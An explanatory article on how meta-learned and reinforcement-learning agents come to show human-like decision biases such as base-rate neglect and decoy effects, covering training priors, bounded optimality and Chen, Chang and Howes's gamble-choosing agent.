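# Meta-learned and reinforcement-learning agents that reproduce human decision biases

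## What the agents are and what counts as a bias

A decision bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard for choices or judgements, such as picking the option with the highest average payoff. Psychologists have documented many biases in people since the 1970s. Researchers have since found several of the same biases in artificial agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward or to predict well. In many cases, the biased choice is about the best the agent can do given its training and how much it can compute. The choice looks irrational only in a setting unlike its training, or against a standard that ignores those limits.

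Suppose a shopper picks an apple over a cake because the apple is healthier. The shopkeeper then adds a third item, the same cake with extra sugar, and the shopper takes the plain cake. The sugary cake is less healthy than the plain one, so adding it should not affect the choice between the apple and the plain cake. Chen, Chang and Howes (2021) use this example in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* to introduce context effects, which are changes in preference between two options caused by adding a third. They trained an agent to choose among gambles, rewarding it for finding the one with the highest expected value. The agent showed the same kind of reversal, although they adjusted its noise and cost settings to fit human data.

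### Agents, rewards and policies

In this literature, an agent is a program that receives observations and selects actions or predictions. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. When researchers write that an agent "prefers" one option, they mean only that its policy selects that option more often.

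The standard formal setting for RL is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use a robot chef as their running example, and it serves here too. If everything in the kitchen is in plain sight, the state is the position of the robot and of every pot and ingredient, the actions are movements, and the reward might be 1 for a finished dish. The robot's task is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

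$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a dish that is two steps away counts for 0.81.

When a kitchen robot's pots are hidden in cupboards, its problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent never sees the true state and gets only observations that depend on it. A good policy must use the whole history of observations and actions, because what the robot saw in a cupboard a minute ago is still useful. Some actions, like opening a door to look inside, bring no reward themselves and are worth taking only for the information. Choice experiments can be described quite naturally as POMDPs, because the true worth of each option is the hidden state and every attempt to assess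 it gives an imperfect reading.

The training distribution is the set of tasks an agent trained on, together with how often each came up. If nine in ten training kitchens kept the pots under the sink, a robot will learn to look there first. In a kitchen with its pots on a high shelf, looking under the sink first wastes time, and someone who had watched the robot only in this kitchen might well call the habit a bias.

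### Learning in two loops

Ordinary RL produces a policy for one task. Meta-learning trains a system across many related tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones, and in meta-RL those tasks are RL problems. Beck and colleagues describe meta-RL as two nested loops. In the inner loop, for example, a robot cook adapts to one kitchen, possibly over several attempts at cooking. In the outer loop, a training algorithm evaluates how well the robot adapted across many kitchens and changes its network so that it adapts better next time.

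This works because a neural network stores information in two places. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it converts inputs to outputs, and training changes them slowly. Its activations are the temporary values it computes as it runs. In a recurrent network, the activations at one step feed into the next, so they can act as a memory. *RL^2* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) used this split. Its network received observations, past actions and rewards, plus a flag when an episode ended, and it kept its activations from one episode to the next within the same task. An ordinary, slow RL algorithm trained the weights. The weights were then frozen, and the network learned unfamiliar tasks quickly through changes in its activations alone. On small problems, it performed nearly as well as hand-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees.

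*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) emphasizes that the fast learner can differ starkly from the outer algorithm that produced it, including in how quickly it updates and how it explores. So if an agent of this kind learns lopsidedly within a task, it may do so because lopsided learning earned more reward across the training tasks, even if the outer algorithm isn't lopsided.

Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024), in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, separate learning "in weights" from learning "in context", and describe meta-training as giving the network a prior over tasks, meaning the expectations it holds before it has any evidence about the present task. A network trained on memory tasks that require comparing the current item with the one shown two or four steps back can then solve the three-step version. It infers which task it is in from the stimuli and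 rewards. In POMDP terms, the task's identity is another part of the hidden state.

The drawbacks of this flexibility are that meta-training takes far more data than ordinary training and that it fits a whole way of learning to one set of tasks, which may work badly on others. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, treat meta-learning mainly as a tool for building good learners whose finished behaviour can be compared with human behaviour. How people came to learn as they do is a separate question that the training process does not settle.

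### The standards

Calling a choice biased requires a standard, and the usual standards sometimes classify the same choice differently. The simplest is expected value, the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A bet with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20 has an expected value of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero.

Expected utility replaces the money in that sum with a measure of how much the money matters to the person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if to maximise expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the person must be able to rank all prospects without cycles, must treat no prospect as infinitely better than another, and must keep the same ranking of two prospects when each is mixed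 with the same chance of a third. A cautious person can turn down the €5 bet and still meet these conditions, so the refusal can be consistent with maximising expected utility even though it doesn't maximise expected money. The standard for an RL agent is less open to dispute, because its programmers wrote the reward function and trained it to maximise expected total reward.

For judgements, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, which says how to combine a prior with new evidence:

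$$p(\mu \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \mu)\, p(\mu)$$

Binz and colleagues give the example of a biologist who has measured three members of a new insect species at 16, 12 and 15 cm and wants to predict the length of the next one. Across species, mean lengths average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The plain average of the three measurements is 14.3 cm. Applying Bayes' rule moves the estimate towards 10 cm, to about 13.8 cm. Answering 14.3 cm neglects the base rate, while answering 12 cm gives the measurements too little weight.

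The shopper breaks a different rule, independence from irrelevant options, by which adding an option should never reverse the ranking of two others. (The condition about mixing in a third prospect also goes by the name of independence. It concerns lotteries and says nothing about the length of the menu.)

Standards of this sort can be very strict. Many RL algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action, a crude but often useful method called epsilon-greedy. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) discusses Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 axioms for rational RL agents, under which such algorithms count as irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, which defines the correct answer, from a prescriptive theory, which recommends how a particular creature should proceed. For example, Peano's axioms define correct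 arithmetic, but they wouldn't help a child who struggles with sums.

### Failing a standard while doing the best possible

The statistician Leonard Savage noticed in the 1960s that his own theory was too demanding. It required someone betting on a remote digit of $\pi$ to work the digit out, since it follows logically from things the person already knows. If the prize is €10, a blind guess among ten digits wins €1 on average, so the calculation is worthwhile only if it costs less than €9 in time and effort. If it costs more, the person does better by guessing, even though guessing violates the theory.

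Missing information can have the same effect. A foraging animal may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no fixed ranking allows. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed in 2014 that such circular choices can bring in the most food when the current options help predict future ones, for instance that one food source is about to vanish or that a better one will soon return. The shopper may be in a similar position, because when an item's worth is hard to judge on its own, comparing it with the others gives more evidence.

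Agents must also decide how long to think. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, describe a driver who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds before the last exit for miles. More thought improves the driver's answer, but by less and less, while the harm from delay keeps growing. The driver should stop thinking when another second would do more harm than good. They also describe a program for emergency medicine that keeps narrowing its estimate of a patient's condition until the expected benefit of further computation reaches zero, then recommends treatment based on that estimate. If we ignored time pressure when judging these decisions, we would find fault with both the driver and the program.

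Bounded optimality makes this idea precise. Russell and Subramanian introduced it into artificial intelligence in the 1990s, and Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, adapted it for psychology. In their formulation the best program $P^*$ for a machine $M$ is

$$P^* = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_M} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim (\langle M,P\rangle, E)} \left[ U(h) \right]$$

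Here $\mathcal{P}_M$ is the set of programs that can run on the machine, $E$ is an environment drawn from those to which the machine has adapted, $h$ is the resulting history of observations and actions, and $U$ scores that history. The maximisation selects a whole program, so a bounded-optimal agent can make particular choices that look foolish even when no better program is available. The agent also doesn't spend its own computation on finding $P^*$. For a trained network, that search is the training run, which ends before the experiment starts.

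The environments in the equation can also differ from the one in which an experimenter tests the agent. Take the insects again. An agent that has adapted to species averaging 10 cm will answer 13.8 for those three measurements. If the test species come from a group averaging 20 cm, with everything else the same, the right answer is about 15.1, and after any three measurements the agent will come in about 1.3 cm too low. Nothing in it has broken. (Goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues in a new setting a goal that matched the intended one only in training, also depends on a gap between training and test.)

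Lewis and colleagues sort explanations of behaviour by whether they need such a gap, a limit on the machine, both, or neither. They sensibly appeal to a gap or a limit only after the simpler explanation has failed to predict the behaviour. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) acknowledge a weakness in this approach. When a prediction fails, the theorist revises the account of the limits and keeps the assumption of optimality, so that assumption is never tested. A sufficiently inventive theorist could presumably find some limit that makes almost any human quirk optimal. Lewis and colleagues reply that only the utility function selects the program, not the human data, though a modeller may still use such data to estimate the machine's limits. Artificial agents help further, because their builders set the training distribution, the network size and the noise, and can change one of these to see whether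 the bias goes away. This shows why the agent is biased, but finding out whether people are biased for the same reason takes separate evidence.

### Where these ideas came from

In 1955, Herbert Simon objected to economists' assumption that people have complete information and unlimited power to calculate. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have, a programme he called bounded rationality. In chess, one of his examples, working out the best move exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet people can still play. He proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset level and then taking it, as someone looking for a flat might.

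In John Anderson's rational analysis, from around 1990, the analyst specifies a goal and an environment, makes as few assumptions as possible about the mind's limits, derives the best behaviour, and compares it with what people do. Anderson and Schooler applied this method to forgetting. The odds that a person will need a piece of information again decline over time in a regular way, so a memory system works well if it lets the information fade at a matching rate.

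Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues emphasize the fit between a simple strategy and its environment, which they call ecological rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a meadow where insects sit on plants. A bird there does better picking them off leaves than chasing them through the air, but the reverse could hold in another meadow. Simple rules can even outperform complex ones. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein reported in 1999 that counting the cues for and against, with equal weight on each, predicted new cases better than linear regression when there were few cases to learn from.

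Computational rationality connects these ideas to artificial intelligence. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the "fallacies" psychologists had catalogued may be a natural consequence if the brain computes rationally with limited resources. For example, a reader may cling to a first interpretation of a sentence after later words have ruled it out. A program that keeps track of only a few interpretations can make the same mistake, because it may have already dropped the correct one. Lieder and Griffiths develop a closely related view in *Resource-rational analysis*, also based on the rational use of limited resources. Meta-learning then supplied a practical method. Deriving the best strategy by hand is often impossible, but a researcher can instead train a network of restricted size on the relevant tasks and observe what it does.

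An agent built this way can end up biased for at least five reasons. Its expectations may fit the tasks it was trained on but not the one it now faces. Its computations may be noisy, in which case it can benefit from comparisons that would be unnecessary if its computations were exact. It may have too little capacity to take in all the evidence. Its learning rule may weight good and bad outcomes differently. Or it may encode each reward relative to the others available in the same setting, so that the values it learns there mislead it in other settings.

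## How a training distribution becomes an agent's expectations

A meta-trained network learns its prior from the mix of tasks in its training. Suppose, for example, that there are two bent coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10% of the time. For each training sequence, a program picks one of the coins at random, tosses it repeatedly, and has the network predict each toss from the ones before. The program never reveals which coin it picked.

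Nine in ten of the training sequences that open with heads come from coin A, so the next toss is heads in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A network that matches this frequency will answer 82%. Someone applying Bayes' rule gets the same number by starting at even odds between the coins, moving to nine to one in favour of A after seeing heads, and averaging the two coins' predictions with those weights. The network can skip these steps because the training sequences already come in the right proportions.

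Now suppose the program uses coin A for nine sequences in ten. After an opening tails, a network trained on this mix should give heads a 50% chance, while a network trained on the even mix should give it 18%. Their predictions differ only because the training mix acts as the prior.

### From matching frequencies to Bayes' rule

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, make this argument in general form. Let $\mu$ be whatever the training program keeps hidden, such as the choice of coin or the mean length of an insect species. Let $p(\mu)$ be how often each value comes up in training, and $x_{1:t}$ the first $t$ observations. A network with weights $\Theta$ assigns a probability $q_\Theta$ to each possible next observation, and training adjusts the weights to maximise

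$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\mu)\,p(x_{1:t+1}\mid\mu)}\left[\log q_\Theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\right]$$

In practice, the program averages over many sampled sequences. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A network scores −0.69 if it gave 50% to the outcome that occurred, but −4.6 if it gave 1%. The hidden $\mu$ affects which sequences the program generates but doesn't appear in the score. The network therefore scores best by making predictions that are good on average over all the tasks that could have produced the sequence so far.

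The statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 which predictions earn the highest expected score. They are those of the posterior predictive distribution,

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1}\mid\mu)\,p(\mu\mid x_{1:t})\,d\mu$$

which averages the predictions for every possible $\mu$, weighted by how probable each $\mu$ is given the data. The 82% above is an instance. Binz and colleagues reproduce the proof, which takes any rival predictor $r$ and subtracts its expected score from that of the posterior predictive distribution. After some regrouping, the difference is

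$$\sum_{x_{1:t}} p(x_{1:t})\;\mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\;\|\;r(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\,\right] \;\ge\; 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so no other predictor can score higher. The factor $p(x_{1:t})$ weights each history by how often it occurs in training. Mistakes therefore lower the score more after common histories than after rare ones, and not at all after histories that never occur.

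Once training ends and the weights are frozen, the network can adapt only through its memory. Ortega and colleagues show that this memory must hold a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the next prediction. For coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the counts of heads and tails are enough. After $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$, or 80% if the first three tosses are all heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, where each point stands for a pair of counts.

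The method needs only samples, so it works even when no one can write down a formula for the prior. Binz and colleagues point out that the samples could come from a large database of insect measurements. They also suggest training an agent on a collection of real-world decision problems, so that its expectations fit the choices people face every day. Flaws in the data would also become part of the prior. If insect collectors tended to keep their biggest specimens, the network would expect insects to be bigger than they are.

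A network can meta-learn "spontaneously", without its designers setting up a collection of tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, must eventually return to a memory state it has been in before. If it keeps returning to that state, the stretches in between amount to separate training sequences from different tasks. The designers can't easily control what the network learns this way, and Ortega and colleagues describe the possible side effects as an open problem in AI safety.

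### Two conditions, and a test

Aitchison's theorem describes the best-scoring predictor. A real network matches that predictor only if the network can represent it and training finds it.

Binz and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about whether the network is expressive enough, because a wide enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. Researchers sometimes keep a network too small on purpose, to see which biases result. The form of the output matters as well. A network that outputs only a mean and a standard deviation can represent only bell curves, and will be wrong whenever the true predictive distribution has two peaks. Binz and colleagues are less confident that training finds the optimum, because they know of no theorem guaranteeing it and cite reported cases from 2021 where it didn't. For most interesting problems, nobody can check, because nobody knows the optimal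 solution.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) chose 14 tasks with known solutions. Ten were prediction tasks with coins, three-sided dice and two kinds of continuous measurement. The other four were two-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers with unknown average rewards. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten recurrent networks per task and compared them with the exact Bayesian solution over 500 episodes. On prediction tasks, they summed the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. On bandits, they compared rewards, because different policies can be equally good.

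The trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the optimum on every task. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour. Networks that had a fixed window on the last few observations instead of recurrent memory performed dramatically worse. Widening the window to the whole episode almost restored performance on some tasks but not on others. Networks with short windows could not implement the optimal solution, so expressiveness matters in practice.

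Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They trained one translator to convert a network's memory state into the state of the exact Bayesian agent, and another to do the reverse, then checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translating the network into the Bayesian agent worked very well, but the reverse was less reliable, probably because the network stores more than it needs to. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are equal, but a network may be in two different states. The match in outputs is more convincing evidence than the similarity of the states, which is weak by itself because even untrained networks often scored well on it.

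This is good evidence for short problems with a few hidden quantities. Mikulik and colleagues say that either condition may fail in more complex problems, and that the solutions meta-learning produces there need further study.

### Choosing instead of predicting

An agent that acts gets less help from its training than one that predicts. A predictor finds out the right answer after each step, whereas an agent that pulls a lever learns only what that lever paid. For this case, Binz and colleagues give the objective as

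$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p(\mu)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]$$

Here $\mu$ fixes the rewards and the transitions between states in one task, $H$ is the number of steps, and the policy $\pi$ chooses each action based on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. The best policy balances collecting reward now against learning about the task for later use. Formulas for it exist in only a few special cases, but any standard RL algorithm can train a network to approximate it, under the same two conditions as before.

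An agent's behavior depends on the training signal as well as the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues describe a network trained to predict what an expert who knows the task would do, rather than to earn reward. If the evidence so far makes it 70% likely that the left lever is best, this network pulls left 70% of the time. An agent trained for reward on the same tasks and given the same evidence would always pull left on its last turn. The first network matches probabilities because that is the best solution to the problem it was trained on. Psychologists have often counted such matching as a bias in people.

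An agent's policy also depends on how long it has to use what it learns. Binz and colleagues report that Lange and Sprekeler found in 2020 that meta-trained agents range from exploring and learning to following a fixed routine without learning. Their behavior depends on how varied and complex the training tasks are and how long the agent's lifetime is. Agents with short lifetimes seek small rewards that are easy to find.

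### The insects, worked through

The biologist's insects make it possible to calculate the effect of a wrong prior exactly. Species means there centred on 10 cm, with standard deviations of 3 cm between species and 2 cm within them. Given $n$ measurements with average $\bar{x}$, the best estimate of the species mean is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{10/9 + n\bar{x}/4}{1/9 + n/4}$$

The 9 and the 4 are the squares of the two standard deviations, so the less variable source of information gets more weight. For measurements of 16, 12 and 15 cm, the sample mean of 14.33 cm gets a weight of 0.871 and the prior mean of 10 cm gets 0.129, which gives an estimate of 13.77 cm.

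When species means centre on 20 cm instead, the agent still weighs the measurements correctly but pulls its estimate towards the wrong centre. Its error equals the weight on the prior times the 10 cm shift, whatever the measurements are. This error is 1.29 cm after three measurements and about 0.15 cm after thirty, when the weight on the prior has fallen to 0.015.

The spread of the species means can also change while their centre stays the same. In every row of this table, the measurements are 16, 12 and 15, and the agent's answer is 13.77.

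| Centre of species means | Their standard deviation | Right answer | The agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 cm | 13.77 cm | none |
| 20 cm | 3 cm | 15.06 cm | 1.29 cm too low |
| 10 cm | 1 cm | 11.86 cm | about 1.9 cm too high |
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 14.28 cm | about 0.5 cm too low |

In the third world, where species are nearly all alike, the agent gives three measurements far too much weight. In the fourth, where species vary enormously, the same agent using the same rule gives them too little. A psychologist who tested it only in the third world would report base-rate neglect, while one who tested it only in the fourth would report the opposite bias, conservatism.

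### The cost of a shift

To compare shifts across different kinds of task, we need a common measure. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the new one, and $J_q(\pi)$ the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on tasks from $q$. The cost of the shift is

$$C(p \to q) = J_q(\pi^*_q) - J_q(\pi^*_p)$$

where $\pi^*_p$ and $\pi^*_q$ are the best policies for the old and the new distribution. The cost can't be negative, because $\pi^*_q$ is by definition the best available on $q$. The formula compares the agent with what was possible in the new world and ignores how well it did in the old one. If the new world pays less for everything but the agent's policy is still the best one there, its earnings fall and the cost is zero.

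If the reward in the insect example is the logarithmic score of each prediction, the old policy loses 3.85 on its first prediction in the world centred on 20 cm, before it has measured anything. It loses 0.16 on the prediction after three measurements and 0.003 on the one after thirty. Over an endless sequence, the losses total only about 5.6. Most of the loss from the wrong prior in this example therefore falls on the first few predictions. This matters because many experiments on judgement give people very little evidence before asking for an answer.

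### Rare tasks and tasks that never occurred

The insect agent recovers because its prior assigns a small probability to species like the new one. In the training world, about one species in 2,300 has a mean above 20 cm.

Ortega and colleagues give a general bound for tasks of this sort. The Bayesian predictor's probability for a sequence is a sum over all training tasks, so it is at least as large as the contribution of the true task, $\mu^*$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of observations gives

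$$\frac{1}{t}\left[\log p(x_{1:t}\mid\mu^*) - \log p(x_{1:t})\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p(\mu^*)}$$

The left side is the average extra loss per prediction, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start. If the task made up one in a thousand of the training tasks, the total extra loss is at most 6.9, or 0.07 per prediction over a hundred predictions. For a task that made up one in a million, the total is at most 13.8, so even a very rare task adds little loss per prediction if the agent sees enough evidence.

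But the bound holds for the exact Bayesian predictor, which a trained network only approximates. Ortega and colleagues claim a close match only for the most probable sequences. Their coin network trained on 100,000 sequences, so a one-in-a-million task had about a 90% chance of never appearing, and the network may have had no training in recognising it. The 1.29 cm error above also assumes a network that follows the exact formula, which it might not do for insects far larger than any in its training.

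Agents that act can also fail to discover that their expectations are wrong, because they partly choose what evidence they see. Suppose an agent has 20 pulls per episode, and a left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 in 999 of 1,000 training tasks, and always gives 1 in the remaining task. Trying the right lever once loses 0.5 if it is worthless, and gains 10 over the whole episode if it is good. Weighted by probability, the loss is about 0.5 and the gain is 0.01, so the best policy is never to try it. If this agent is then put in a world where the right lever always gives 1, it collects 10 when it could have collected 20. A single pull of the right lever would correct its expectations, but it never makes that pull. If the training episodes had been longer than 999 pulls, testing the right lever once would have been worthwhile, and the agent would have learned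 to do it.

For a task that never occurred in training, $p(\mu^*)$ is zero, so the right side of the bound is infinite and the bound doesn't limit how badly the agent can do. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is one such task for the coin network. It trained only on coins with a fixed chance of heads, so the best it can do is count. If the sequence starts with heads, the counting rule never gives the correct next toss more than a 50% probability, however long the pattern continues, whereas a child would see the pattern within ten tosses. The network has met this history before, because ordinary coins produce ten alternating tosses about once in 2,800 sequences, and counting was the right response each time.

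Some new tasks also produce histories that never occurred in training. These histories have zero weight in the proof of Aitchison's theorem, so two networks can perform equally well in training and respond to them completely differently. How much the shift hurts performance then depends on which network the training run happened to produce. According to Ortega and colleagues, a network's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on how it generalises, especially when sequences run longer than in training. Mikulik and colleagues tested this by training networks on 20 steps and running them for 30, and the networks stayed close to optimal. This was an easy test, though, because only the length was new and the tasks still came from the training distribution.

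Ortega and colleagues note that training for the best average score leaves agents brittle when the designers' assumptions about the world are wrong. They suggest making tasks more or less frequent according to how well the agent does on them, which can produce more cautious strategies. Correcting a network's prior after training is harder. Someone can replace the 10 with a 20 in the formula for the insects, but a network has no such number to edit. Binz and colleagues point out that changing a network's assumptions requires generating new data and training it again from scratch.

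## Context effects from comparing options under noise

The insect agent gave wrong answers because its expectations came from a different environment. An agent can also look biased in the environment it trained for, if it has to calculate its options' values and often makes errors. For such an agent, an option it should never choose can still be useful evidence about the others.

### The three effects in people

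Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) take their main test case in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* from a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Wedell. He asked people to choose between gambles such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. Both are worth about $10 on average, so the choice is hard. He then added a third gamble, called the decoy. One decoy, a 78% chance of $10, has worse odds and a smaller prize than the first gamble, but better odds than the second. Another, a 62% chance of $13, has worse odds and a smaller prize than the second gamble, but a bigger prize than the first. Psychologists call the gamble with both better odds and a bigger prize than the decoy the target, and the other original gamble the competitor.

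Each participant saw every pair of gambles twice, once with each decoy. In about 20% of pairs they chose the target both times, which means they switched gambles when the decoy moved. This is the attraction effect. Some of these switches would happen by chance, so Wedell also counted the pairs in which people chose the competitor both times. Switches towards the target were more common than switches towards the competitor for three of the four decoy positions he tried. The fourth position favoured neither gamble and showed no such difference.

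The compromise effect comes from a decoy that is more extreme than the target. Adding a 50% chance of $20 to Wedell's pair puts the 67% gamble in the middle, and people then choose it more often. The similarity effect comes from a decoy that is nearly identical to the target and equally valuable. The decoy takes choices away from the target, so people choose the competitor more often than the target. Trueblood found all three effects in 2012 with a task that didn't involve money. Participants saw two kinds of evidence against each of three criminal suspects and judged which suspect was most likely to be guilty.

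Many psychologists took these effects as proof that people don't maximise value. Tversky and Simonson wrote in 1993 that "people err by complicating rather than by simplifying the task", because they attend to an option that should not affect their choice.

### What an inferior option reveals

Howes and colleagues reply that the decoy does make a difference to someone who is unsure what the options are worth. Suppose the values of a target T, a competitor C and a decoy D are independent draws from the same distribution. There are six equally likely orderings, and T beats D in three of them: T>C>D, T>D>C and C>T>D. T also beats C in two of those three, so

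$$P(T>C \mid T>D) = \frac{2/6}{3/6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Without the comparison, the probability was one half. If the values are equally likely to be anything from €0 to €30, each option is worth €15 on average before the comparison. An option that beats a random rival is probably better than average, so after the comparison T is worth €20 on average and D €10, while C stays at €15.

This information is useless to anyone who already knows the exact values. If a shopper's own estimate picks the better of T and C only 60% of the time and now favours C, it gives odds of 3 to 2 for C, while the comparison gives odds of 2 to 1 for T. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, multiplying the odds gives 4 to 3 for T, so the shopper should take T, although without the decoy the right choice would have been C. A shopper whose estimate is right 80% of the time should stay with C.

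Howes and colleagues built this into a model that chooses among three gambles. The model receives a noisy calculation of each gamble's value, the order of the three odds and the order of the three prizes. It then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given these observations. To compute these expected values, they simulated between one and fifty billion sets of gambles and averaged the true values across the sets that gave the same observations. The coin network's 82% came from the same matching of frequencies.

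The order of the odds and prizes is quite informative about each gamble's value, even without the exact numbers. In the simulated world they fitted to Wedell's gambles, the odds are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and prizes follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on 19.60 with a spread of 8.08. Of three random odds, the best averages 75%, the middle one 50% and the worst 25%. The three prizes average about 26.4, 19.6 and 12.8. Multiplying the average odds for a gamble's rank by the average prize for its rank gives its expected value when only the order is known.

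| Arrangement | Target | Competitor | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction, target has the best odds | 14.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Attraction, target has the biggest prize | 13.2 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Compromise, decoy has the best odds | 9.8 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Compromise, decoy has the biggest prize | 9.8 | 9.6 | 6.6 |

The target comes first in every row, but only narrowly in the compromise rows. If the spread of prizes were 5 instead of 8.08, the gamble with the best odds would average 11.5 and the compromise would still average 9.8. The order alone would then favour the gamble with the best odds. Howes and colleagues also report that the size of the compromise effect depends on the distribution of prizes.

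They attribute the similarity effect to substitution. Suppose two gambles would each be chosen half the time. If a decoy nearly identical to one of them is added, the two similar gambles split that half, and each is chosen about a quarter of the time. The model therefore chooses the decoy quite often, as did Trueblood's participants, who chose it about 20% of the time.

With exact calculations, the model never reversed its preferences. Reversals became more common as the calculations grew noisier, but less common as the comparisons grew noisier. The attraction effect also depends on how the probability of winning correlates with the size of the prize. In many real settings the correlation is negative, because bigger prizes are less likely. The effect stayed fairly strong until the correlation reached about −0.9, then dropped quickly. At −1 it turned negative, because all the gambles are then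 worth the same and the decoy draws choices away from the target.

### An agent that pays for its calculations

The model of Howes and colleagues receives all its observations without penalty, whereas the agent that Chen and colleagues trained must decide which observations are worth a penalty. Chen and colleagues set the problem up as a POMDP whose hidden state is three gambles, each with a probability and a prize. At each step, the agent takes one of twelve actions.

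| Action | How many | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two gambles on odds or on prize | 6 | "greater", "equal" or "less", at a small cost |
| Calculate one gamble's value | 3 | a noisy number, at a cost |
| Choose a gamble | 3 | 1 if it has the highest expected value, otherwise −1 |

A calculation for gamble $i$ returns

$$E_i = p_i^{\alpha} v_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

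where $p_i$ is the probability, $v_i$ the prize and $\sigma$ the calculation noise. The exponent $\alpha$ distorts the probability unless it equals 1. A comparison goes wrong in a different way. With a set probability, the agent gets one of the three answers at random, and one time in three the random answer is the right one. With that probability at 0.1, about 7% of comparisons are wrong.

A right choice earns 2 more than a wrong one, so a calculation that reduces the reward by 0.1 is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right choice by more than 5 percentage points, while a comparison that reduces the reward by 0.01 needs to raise that chance by more than only half a point. The agent has to learn these trade-offs from reward, and it isn't required to make any comparisons.

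Chen and colleagues gave the agent its history of results as its state and trained it with standard deep RL methods. Each agent trained on 3 million samples, and they averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds. As in the earlier model, the odds were uniform and the prizes centred on 19.60. (Chen and colleagues give the spread of prizes as 5. They also report that a perfect agent would average 16.29, which fits the earlier 8.08 better, since a spread of 5 would give about 15.4.)

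To test whether comparing options increases earnings, they trained two restricted agents alongside the full one, which they call the integrated agent. One could only calculate and the other could only compare. With no noise, the integrated and calculation-only agents both earned close to the maximum. All the agents did worse as noise increased, but the integrated agent earned more than the other two at every level of noise. Unlike the other two, the calculation-only agent could not use the order of the odds and prizes, so the integrated agent's lead over it shows that this information added more to earnings than it cost to obtain.

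*Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chang and Howes, 2020) describes an earlier version that earned 10 or −10 for its choice. The paper concludes that engineers should sometimes give RL agents the ability to compare options. This seems right for agents with noisy estimates, though the evidence comes from small gambling problems.

Because the reward is either 1 or −1, the agent receives the same −1 whether it misses the best gamble by a cent or by ten dollars. It therefore learns to pick the gamble most likely to be best, which is usually but not always the one with the highest average value. The two could differ when one gamble has a small chance of being far better than the rest.

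### Three effects from one policy

The integrated agent, with one policy and one set of parameters, showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects in the same directions as Trueblood's participants. With a second set of parameters, it matched Wedell's results, preferring the target in three sets of gambles and showing no preference in the fourth, neutral set.

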